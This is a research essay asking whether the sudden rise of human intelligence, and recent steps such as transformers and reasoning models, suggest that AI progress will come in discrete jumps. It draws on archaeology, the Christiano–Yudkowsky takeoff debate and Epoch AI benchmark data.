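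The culture and capacity accounts are also compatible. A mind that loses track after two steps can't pass on a ten-step recipe, so greater capacity may have made human culture open-ended. Culture then raised capacity, for example through writing. But the bonobo with the keyboard could make only limited use of the share of human culture it had.

### How sudden the change was

Archaeologists can work out how hard early humans' tools were to make, though they can't observe what the toolmakers thought. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in toolmaking sequences from the last 3.3 million years. To estimate what individuals can achieve without cumulative culture, they used other primates' tools, experiments in which inexperienced people struck stones, and stones broken at random. Arizona State University's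 *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) puts this baseline at one to six steps.

Tools stayed within the baseline until about 1.8 million years ago. Courthouse News reports that the earliest took two to four steps to make. For the next 1.2 million years, toolmakers used four to seven steps, barely above what a beginner could manage. After about 600,000 years ago, the range widened to five to eighteen. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins, the human branch of the family, relied on cumulative culture by then. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates this reliance to a similar period, partly because people began to attach stone points to wooden shafts, a skill that is very hard to learn just by watching.

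A toolmaker who got 90 percent of steps right would finish a seven-step tool 48 percent of the time and an eighteen-step tool only 15 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the figures would be 93 and 83 percent. Real toolmakers can correct some mistakes, but long sequences still favour people who make few mistakes or have someone to teach them.

This date is open to doubt for two reasons. *Complexity and technological evolution* questions whether researchers have shown that culture makes technology more complex, since an improvement can also make a tool simpler. The count also includes only stone tools, so a community that developed sophisticated rope, baskets or stories would look no more advanced than one that had none of these.

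What happened before 600,000 years ago is also uncertain. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools. If they passed it on for about a million years and hardly improved it, reliable copying doesn't by itself make knowledge grow, which fits Morgan and Feldman's view. But *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individuals could have reinvented such tools. In that case, the lack of long gaps shows only that there were always hominins clever enough to do so.

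Other inventions arrived at widely separated times. The archaeologist Alastair Key gives these approximate dates in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026), a review that concentrates on Africa.

| Years ago | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Stone flakes made on purpose |
| 1.75 million | Hand-axes |
| 1.5 million | Regular manufacture of bone tools |
| 780,000 | Definite use of fire |
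| 400,000 or more | Wooden structures, digging sticks and spears |
| 320,000 to 280,000 | Stones shaped in advance to yield a planned flake, in South Africa and Kenya |
| 77,000 to 70,000 | Finely worked stone points in a distinctive regional style |

Key describes the transitions between species and between technologies as gradual and overlapping. The rise after 600,000 years ago was rapid by archaeological standards, but 600,000 years is about 24,000 generations, so no toolmaker would have noticed the change.

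In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) judged how people must have taught each of 103 Stone Age skills and customs for it to survive. They conclude that people could explain things openly, perhaps with both gestures and words, at least 600,000 years ago, but place a "crucial tipping point" for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. That period overlaps with the one Berwick and Chomsky chose, but in this account modern language followed a long development instead of starting from nothing.

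Some of the apparent acceleration may be an illusion, because older objects have had more time to rot or disappear. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study of modern African foragers, whose minds are as capable as anyone's but who may leave few lasting traces of their symbols. So a lack of beads and carvings doesn't prove that earlier people lacked symbolic thought. But Colagè and d'Errico also cite researchers who tested whether better preservation explains the rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago and concluded that the rise was real.

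The evidence counts most against the idea of a single sudden ability. It fits better with a long increase in capacity that at some point allowed knowledge to accumulate much faster. Biological and cultural changes also drove each other. For example, stone tools reduced the chewing that food required, which allowed teeth and jaws to shrink, and people with smaller teeth then depended more on tools. Key suggests that similar loops shaped the human hand and probably began before the oldest known tools.

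If many such changes together produced the human gain, it was not strictly a discrete gain, however large the final difference from chimpanzees. That would equally weaken the argument that the gain can't recur because its one special cause is used up and the hope that engineers could repeat it by finding one special cause of their own.

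## How much one past gain can tell us about another

Only one known species has gone from an ape's abilities to a human's, yet many forecasts about AI start from that case. If natural selection produced such a large and rapid gain without planning, AI developers might come across one too.

How far to trust this inference depends on why the human gain happened. If a steel bridge collapses because of rust, owners of other steel bridges should worry, but owners of stone bridges have learned very little.

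### What natural selection favoured

Christiano (2018) objects in *Takeoff speeds* that chimpanzees did not evolve to do science or build technology. The abilities that later gave humans their huge advantage hardly mattered in a chimpanzee's life. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but an individual gains little from passing on knowledge, even if its group gains a lot. Those changes could therefore remain unused for millions of years, then spread quickly once circumstances favored them. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. Christiano expects them to adopt each simple improvement as they find it, so that no large stock of them builds up.

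A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, offers the analogy of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late in his studies and learns it much faster than a beginner would. On a graph, his algebra would leap suddenly while his physics rose steadily. If he had studied algebra all along, both curves would be fairly smooth.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Annual growth would go from about 3 percent to 19 percent and then to 100 percent. He expects AI to develop quickly, but he does not think the world will skip the middle stage.

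He also argues that there is a limit to how much the human case can teach. Suppose that intelligence improves smoothly whenever something selects for it directly. Even then, a species might rise suddenly because selection had neglected the relevant abilities. Call the probability of this q. If intelligence instead improves in jumps by its nature, the probability of a sudden rise is at most 1. The sudden rise of humans can therefore favour jumps by at most

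1 / q to 1.

If q is 50 percent, the limit is two to one, and someone who started at even odds should be at most 67 percent confident that intelligence improves in jumps. If q is 20 percent, the limit is five to one, and the same person should be at most 83 percent confident. Nobody can measure q, but a person can treat the human case as decisive only if they think Christiano's explanation was very unlikely from the start.

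### Replies to Christiano

In a written debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a process that selects for general ability should follow a somewhat different curve from one that reached it by accident. But he accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance, by noting that circumstances differ and then assuming by default that progress is smooth. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet brains selected for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other humans could also design nuclear power plants. He concludes that some small change in design must bring many abilities at once. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology but less than 10 percent of the human impact on the world.

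This is good evidence that such changes exist, but weaker evidence that developers will come across one suddenly. A car without spark plugs has more than 95 percent of its parts but doesn't run. Someone who tries to drive it every day will soon look for the missing part. The ancestors of chimpanzees, on Christiano's account, had little use for the abilities such a change would have given them. According to Vinding, nuclear power plants are also evidence of what culture can do, not only brains.

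Ngo splits Christiano's objection into two claims. He gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent. A commenter asked why these estimates had moved Ngo only slightly toward expecting a sudden rise. Ngo answered that each further level of argument made him less confident that they were arguing about the right thing.

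His doubt about chimpanzees comes partly from research on how skills survive copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, it lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) learners. That is 10 learners at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Culture might therefore be almost useless to a species until its memory and social skills are good enough, and then quickly become very useful. Even a breeder who selected animals for culture from the start would see the same steep rise. But as another commenter replied, catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. If easy skills become teachable long before hard ones, the total number of skills could still grow gradually.

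Ngo's doubt about developers comes partly from the history of their field. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the kind of program behind most of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. While researchers neglect a good idea, computers keep getting faster, and the idea may have a much larger effect when somebody tries it. This holds only if good ideas help more when computing power is plentiful. If ideas and computing power can replace each other, steady growth in computing power will smooth out the effect of late discoveries. Ngo is unsure which is true, but thinks ideas in modern machine learning mainly help researchers use computing power.

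He also gives a reason to side with Christiano. An animal that lacks a vital ability dies, but an incomplete AI can still be useful because people can do the parts of a job that it can't. This makes it more likely that AI's usefulness will rise smoothly, even if some of its abilities appear suddenly.

### Pope's bottleneck

Quintin Pope instead attributes the human leap to culture. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture saved even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. Human brains could therefore have improved gradually while human abilities rose sharply, because culture preserved learning that would otherwise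 have been lost.

Pope argues that AI training has no such bottleneck. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what the model learns, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. He concludes that forecasters who accept this explanation have no reason to cite human evolution. He still thinks AI could improve quickly if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data, but he doubts that either would produce as large a jump as culture did for humans.

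Pope's factor of 100,000 is only an illustration, because one adjustment in a brain and one generation of selection do not produce equal progress. The bottleneck also never blocked all learning. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers can inherit dams. If animals had been passing on some learning for millions of years, the leap may have depended less on how much they could pass on than on the discovery of something especially worth passing on, such as the use of fire or a language of symbols. Pope's explanation would then be incomplete, and AI might still have such a discovery to make.

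*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* raises a more basic objection. If human civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely have taken this as a sign that AI would improve steadily too. Its actual sudden rise must therefore be at least some evidence that AI will improve suddenly. This is correct as a matter of probability, and Pope goes too far when he dismisses evolution entirely. But the evidence may be weak. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a bottleneck explains the whole leap, and that AI has no such bottleneck, should change their forecast only a little.

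Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), thinks human evolution is a poor analogy for the development of AI and gives more weight to what he calls autonomous learning. He means the way people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and no teacher to tell them which ideas were right. An AI that learned to do this could improve a great deal without a better design. This would be a different cause from the one Pope describes, and Pope's argument about training does not rule it out.

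### The later accelerations

Human progress has also sped up more than once. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* lists successively shorter periods, with cultural transmission lasting tens of thousands of years, agricultural civilisation thousands, industrial civilisation centuries and the information age decades. Farming and science did not need a new kind of brain, and they came long after people had begun to pass on what they learned. This suggests that one large gain did not prevent later ones.

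The list proves little, because anyone can divide the past into periods that get shorter toward the present. A person might list a childhood of 18 years, a career of ten, a job of two and a meeting that began this morning, but their life isn't accelerating. Growth rates are better evidence because they don't depend on how someone divides the past. Population grew much faster after farming began than before it, and faster again after industrialisation. These gains were large but apparently didn't come in discrete jumps. Astral Codex Ten shows British output following a smooth curve, with no visible break at the Industrial Revolution.

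Pope could reply that writing, printing and schools only improved the sharing of knowledge that language had already made possible. But such later improvements can also have large effects, as Yudkowsky argued about the printing press.

### Combining the analogies

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out a method in 2021 for weighing many such arguments together. It concerns AI that can do almost all the economically important mental work that people do, or can quickly learn to. The project looks for evidence in five places:

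- **Human evolution:** Did intelligence rise quickly among hominids, and had selection for it become much stronger by then?
- **The human brain:** Does the cortex have much the same structure throughout, which might mean that intelligence needs only a simple design?
- **Human culture and history:** Did a new way of organising work, such as the scientific method, suddenly give people much more control over nature?
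- **Machine learning:** Do current systems gain broad abilities from more computing power or small changes in design?
- **The longer history of AI:** Have general methods with plenty of computing power kept beating programs full of human expertise?

Christiano objects that if selection for intelligence became much stronger among hominids, their rapid rise doesn't show that improvements were easy to find.

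A naive Bayes classifier then combines the answers. For each finding, someone estimates how likely it would be if further gains in intelligence were easy, and how likely if they were hard. The ratio of these estimates is how much the finding should shift the odds, and the classifier multiplies the ratios together. It is called "naive" because it treats the findings as independent of one another once we know whether gains are easy or hard.

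Suppose the odds are even at first, and each of three findings favours easy gains by two to one. The odds become

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1,

which is a probability of 8/9, or 89 percent. But all three findings might reflect one underlying fact, for example that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain. Then the second and third findings add nothing, the odds are only two to one, and the probability is 67 percent. The evidence about hominids and the evidence about brains overlap in just this way, so anyone who uses the method has to look for such links.

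The method keeps doubt about a finding separate from doubt about its relevance. Suppose a uniform cortex has a 60 percent probability if gains are easy and a 30 percent probability if they are hard. Someone who starts at even odds and is certain that the cortex is uniform would raise their probability that gains are easy to 67 percent. Someone only 80 percent sure would raise it to about 61 percent, because a non-uniform cortex would be evidence against easy gains.

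The model has four outputs, though the classifier estimates only the two about difficulty.

| Output | What it means for AI |
|---|---|
| How hard improvements are at the human level | If they are hard, AI is unlikely to reach that level in a sudden burst |
| How quickly difficulty grows beyond that level | If it grows quickly, an intelligence explosion is unlikely |
| Whether intelligence has an upper limit near the human level | If it does, AI cannot get far ahead of people |
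| Whether progress depends mainly on the intelligence already reached | If it depends more on experiments or other outside factors, smarter machines will speed it up less |

Outside factors can limit even a mind that runs on a computer. If someone ran an emulated brain a million times faster than normal, every other computer would seem a million times slower to it.

The method cannot strengthen weak analogies. Its estimates come from people's judgement, and its machine learning examples date from 2021. But it forces people who disagree to say which finding they doubt or which ratio they would change.

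### What observers are bound to see

The evolution of human intelligence is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that all observers will find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely that happens. We would therefore see the same thing whether intelligence arises on half of all Earth-like planets or on one in a trillion.

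This is a problem for Chalmers's argument that engineers should be able to match what blind evolution achieved. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match all the computation in the evolution of intelligence. If computing power doubles every two years, a century brings 50 doublings, a roughly million-billion-fold increase. Engineers who copied evolution might also have to run it many times before it produced intelligence. If the chance of success on Earth was one in a thousand, they would need another ten doublings, or 20 years. If it was one in a trillion, they would need about 80 more years. Selecting directly for intelligence should take much less computation, so these are not forecasts of when AI will arrive.

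Other evidence is useful despite this problem, because people would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were clever. Shulman, in a set of slides, considers octopuses, crows and elephants, whose common ancestor resembled a flatworm. Their intelligence suggests that evolution can get fairly easily from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities. He sees three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may also evolve easily, or the step up to it from a crow or chimpanzee may be hard. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to improve, and observers may arise only on planets with such luck.

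The human gain took only a few million years, but that doesn't prove it was easy. Suppose a step is equally likely to happen at any moment and has 500 million years to happen. If it takes five billion years on average, it will happen in time on about one planet in ten. If it takes 500 billion, it will happen in time on about one in a thousand. On the planets where it does, the average wait is about 246 million years for the easier step and 250 million for the harder one. Observers there could hardly tell from the wait that one step was a hundred times harder than the other.

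If there were several very hard steps, however, we would expect them to be spread across the whole 500 million years, not crowded into the last few million. So human evolution may include one great stroke of luck, but probably not many.

### How often such gains happen

We can't estimate a frequency from one case, so it helps to look at how often other innovations have recurred. In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006), the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that supposedly evolved only once with 55 that evolved more than once. The supposedly unique ones were generally much older. This may be because early evolution was less repeatable, or because other instances of them died out and left no trace. Vermeij concluded that the evidence for uniqueness was weak.

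We can't infer from the lists that 23 out of 78 innovations, or 29 percent, are unique, because the lists are not a random sample and the count depends on how broadly one describes each innovation. Human culture is also an odd case, since it appears to be unique but is very recent. The first species able to ask how often such a culture has evolved will find no other, because other species have had no time to evolve one.

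"Repeated" also has a different meaning here, because it refers to the same gain in separate lineages rather than successive gains in one. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, but their gains did not add up to better flight in any one of them. Vermeij's study gives some reason to expect that a gain like the human one could happen again in another lineage, perhaps including machines. It gives almost no evidence about whether a lineage that has already made the gain can make another of the same size.

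AI Impacts' survey of technology found ten jumps of more than a century's progress, but the group mostly examined trends in which someone suspected a jump, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in its sample. The survey supports Christiano's view that measures of a technology's performance usually improve without large jumps. It can't rule out an enormous gain that happens smoothly.

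A low base rate matters a great deal in a calculation like the project's. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI will make a jump of that size. Three independent findings that each favour a jump by two to one would raise the chance to about 30 percent, compared with 89 percent if the starting chance were 50 percent. If all three findings reflected the same fact, they would raise the 5 percent chance only to about 10 percent.

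Ngo doubts that technology in general is the right comparison, because the computing power behind AI has become exponentially cheaper. He suggests comparing AI with fields that depend as directly on a resource with a falling price, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing. Counting the jumps in those fields would give forecasters a better starting point than 5 percent or even odds.

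## Whether AI progress has come in repeated steps

The recent history of AI has three obvious candidates for jumps. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Companies then trained such models with far more data and computing power, an approach known as scaling. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. If each of these was a large gain from one identifiable change, AI has already had repeated jumps.

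### Steps, bends and curves

Suppose the water in a bath is rising by a centimetre a minute. If someone tips in a bucket of water that adds five centimetres, the level jumps and then rises at the old rate, which is a step. If someone instead opens a second tap, the level starts rising twice as fast without jumping, which is a change of slope. The second tap adds as much water as the bucket in five minutes, and far more in an hour. If someone turns up a single tap little by little, the level follows a smooth curve with no sudden change in its rate.

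These shapes are hard to tell apart in data on AI. A chart of record scores always looks like a staircase, because the record moves only when a company releases a better model. A rise counts as a step only if it is much larger than the usual gap between records and larger than the measurement error. Many small steps can add up to a straight line, so a steady trend rules out large steps but not small ones.

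The way a test is scored can make gradual progress look like a sudden step. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that language models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as they grew, and called these abilities "emergent". On tests such as adding long numbers, small models scored close to zero and larger ones did well, and nobody could have predicted this from the small models' scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that most of the jumps came from scoring that gave no credit for nearly right answers.

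Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and five successive models get 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the digits right. If errors are independent, they get the whole answer right 0.1, 0.6, 3, 11 and 35 percent of the time. Marking only whole answers makes this steady improvement look like a sudden jump in the last model or two. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the improvement became much smoother. They were right that such a jump doesn't show a sudden change inside the model. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the model may still become useful to people quite suddenly.

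A scale can also hide a step. A model that already scores 98 out of 100 can gain at most two more points on that test, however much it improves. On a logarithmic chart that runs from one second to one month, a doubling takes up only about a twentieth of the height.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gets around the limits of single tests by combining dozens of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. (A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems.) Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a steepness a. The model's expected score is

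1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A model one unit better scores 73 percent, and a model two units better scores 88 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. This lets Epoch AI compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models share benchmarks with each of them.

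Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. If scores rise in a straight line over time, successive models' odds of success on a given benchmark grow by the same factor every year, much as a chess player's odds of beating a given opponent do when the player's rating rises steadily.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change of slope among the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. Two straight lines fitted the records better than one, and the best fit had them meeting in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. With so few records, the rate could have increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI did not compare this fit with a smooth exponential curve.

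Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for AI progress over time, including a straight line, several accelerating curves, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. Separate lines predicted best on three of four measures of ability. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so progress may instead have accelerated smoothly.

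On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and companies have not trained them to work under these conditions. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might not show up. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress has clearly sped up in those fields, but the evidence is much weaker for work that is hard to check.

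With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the earlier kind. The table lists some of the record scores.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1, an early reasoning model | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
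| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose by almost 16 points a year. Astra's score was slightly above the 165 that the trend predicts for its release date, but well within the margin of error. A larger rise may have followed. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives a current record of 174. The trend predicts about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. But Globaia also gives GPT-4 a score of 122 instead of 126, so its figures may not be comparable with those in the table. Even if 174 is right, one score at the edge of the range is not enough to establish a new step.

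### How large the step was

On the day the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's two trend lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. By AI Impacts' measure, this was a very small discontinuity, less than a sixth the size of the jump that chess programs made in 2007.

The change of slope mattered more than the original step. If the older trend had continued unchanged to September 2026, it would have reached about 145, some 20 points below the trend for reasoning models. The step accounts for less than a quarter of that gap, and the steeper slope for the rest. Nobody knows how the older kind of model would have improved if companies had kept working on it, so the 20 points are only a rough estimate.

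The two lines also help explain why the earlier study put the bend in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. That study required its lines to meet. The two later trend lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, so a method that doesn't allow a step has to put the bend too early.

### ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons

Another test, ARC-AGI-3, seems to show a much larger jump in 2026. A model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was about 0.5 percent at the release in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra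 a "meaningful step change".

Whether it was one depends on the scale. In percentage points, the record rose by about 7 a month between March and July and by about 24 a month between July and September, which looks like a sharp acceleration. In odds, it rose from about 0.005 to about 0.43 in the first four months (86-fold) and then to about 1.7 in the next six weeks (fourfold). Both rates are close to threefold a month, so on this scale there was no acceleration. Three scores are too few to show which scale is better, and the test also rewards models for using few moves, so its scores aren't simply chances of success.

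Astra has a second score, 99.9 percent, which should not be compared with the others. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that a special setup for this run let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard setup erases that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. Comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Opus 5's 30 percent would therefore credit the new model with the effect of a better memory. Still, this one change to the software around the model removed nearly all of its remaining failures on the test. That is a discrete gain, though a narrow one that can't be repeated on the same test.

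METR's time horizon is closer to a measure of real work. It is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI found that growth in this measure also sped up in 2024, by about 40 percent, but the measure can't show whether there was another step in 2026. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a time horizon of 289 minutes, with a margin of error from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the pace that Globaia gives, that is 14 months of progress, so a step worth a year could easily go unnoticed. METR also warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that length by then.

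### What changed in reasoning models

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Reasoning models then get further training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its working. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that led to correct ones. The model learns to try different approaches and correct its own mistakes, so it can make good use of more time when answering a question.

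The Chinese company DeepSeek provided something close to a controlled experiment by building two models on the same pre-trained network. It released V3, a conventional model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Epoch AI's index gives V3 a score of 133 and R1 a score of 140, a gain equivalent to about a year of progress at the old rate. This comparison is good evidence that the new training caused the gain. Epoch AI estimates that this training took less than a fifth of the computing power that pre-training had taken. R1 also had a longer time horizon, about 27 minutes compared with 18 for V3, though the margins of error overlap.

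The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, distinguishes between getting more from such models by spending more on reinforcement learning (RL) and by letting the finished model think for longer. He argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer thinking. In a paper version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that RL would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the improvement from 100 times more thinking.

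One reason is that a model learns so little from each attempt in RL. In pre-training, it learns from predicting every token in a text. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the answer was right. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord calculates that this gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss, per 10,000 tokens. It is often much less. If a model solves a problem half the time, the result carries one bit, but at one success in ten it carries 0.47 bits, and at one in a hundred 0.08. The model therefore learns less from longer and harder tasks for the same amount of computing.

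### Why part of the gain could happen only once

Companies could afford large increases in RL because they were spending almost nothing on it at first. Suppose RL costs 0.1 percent as much as pre-training. A hundredfold increase brings it to 10 percent, so the total cost of training rises by only about 10 percent. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, a hundredfold increase in RL makes the total cost about fifty times as high.

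| Cost of RL compared with pre-training | Total cost after a hundredfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.1 times as much |
| 1 percent | 2 times as much |
| 10 percent | 10 times as much |
| 100 percent | 50 times as much |

Ord thinks this cheap period made progress look better than it was. The period resembles Vinding's steps from zero, though the limit here is the budget. A company could increase RL 10,000-fold again, but if it already spends 50 million dollars on RL, that would cost 500 billion. Ord concludes that most further gains from RL will require models to think for much longer. This is a greater financial burden than training because the company pays for it every time someone uses the model, rather than once.

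Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how RL scales. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. If that continued, an answer that costs a hundred times too much today would be affordable in two to three years, so the cost of longer thinking would delay progress but not stop it.

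### What happened after the cheap period

The period when companies could scale up RL with little extra compute may have ended in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that RL used about 10 percent as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and between 10 and 100 percent as much for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Both figures are partly guesswork, since companies rarely publish them. If these easy increases in RL had been the main source of faster progress, the index should have begun rising more slowly around then. Instead, it kept rising by 14 to 16 points a year for at least another year.

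The newest models also haven't needed to think much longer to improve. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher on the firm's index than OpenAI's previous best model while using fewer tokens. Each token was more expensive, though, so the new model cost about 60 percent more to run at its highest setting. Business Standard reported that Astra's score on a test of operating a computer rose from 66 to 73 percent, while the time per task fell from 75 minutes to 40.

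The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 percentage points on a test of office projects with 22 percent fewer output tokens, and gained 5.2 points on another test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own figures, and one of the tests is internal, but they show the same trend as the independent results.

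Ord's forecast that progress would depend on much longer thinking has therefore done badly so far, though his account of the first gain may still be right. OpenAI might have found better ways to do RL, or it might have gone back to larger pre-training runs, which would explain GPT-6 Astra's higher price per token. In either case, RL could be scaled up from almost nothing only once, but other improvements have so far made up for the end of that gain.

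### Many small improvements or a few large ones

If other improvements keep arriving, it matters whether they come from a steady supply of small ideas or from a few rare inventions. Genewein and colleagues get their figure of roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three rates. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing power for the same money, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Hardware and spending together multiply computing power by 3.75, more than the threefold gain from algorithms, so much of the growth would still be smooth even if algorithms improved only in occasional leaps. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would make algorithms the larger source of growth.

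Genewein and colleagues attribute the improvement in algorithms mostly to many small, cumulative changes, citing work from 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing well-known improvements from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements from the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

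They then compared transformers with an older kind of network, the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with more computing power, while many other improvements helped small and large models about equally. When they extrapolated to the largest models, the total came to about 7,000-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers.

One invention can contribute to progress for a long time if its advantage grows with computing power. Suppose a new design has no advantage at first, but its advantage doubles whenever computing power grows tenfold. After a millionfold increase, it is 64 times as efficient as the old design, and after another millionfold increase, about 4,000 times. If computing power grows steadily, so does the advantage. Someone who looked only at the trend would see steady progress and might credit it to hundreds of small ideas.

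Gundlach and colleagues have the more direct evidence, because they tested the improvements one by one. But they had to extrapolate from small experiments to vastly larger models, and a factor of about three remains unexplained. Their result also depends on using the LSTM as the starting point. If they are right, progress depends more on growth in computing power than it seems to, and it could slow if that growth stopped before anyone found another design as good.

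### Three repetitions or one trend

Scaling is the weakest candidate for a discrete step. Around 2020, researchers showed that models improve predictably as they get larger. That was an important single discovery, but companies acted on it through years of rising spending. The transformer was one identifiable change, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of its benefit came later, as computing power grew. Nobody can compare the gain from the transformer with the gain from reasoning models, because Epoch AI's data begin in December 2021, more than four years after the transformer appeared. Reasoning models did produce a step, but it was equal to only about nine months to a year of progress, and their faster rate of improvement has since added much more.

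The record therefore fits one continuing trend that became steeper in 2024 better than it fits three repeated steps. This gives some support to people who expect further large gains. The transformer and reasoning are different inventions, but both let engineers turn extra computing power into more ability, and reasoning built on the level the transformer had reached. In this broad sense, the gain has happened twice. Two cases are too few to show how often such inventions arrive, and neither produced a single leap close to the difference between apes and humans.

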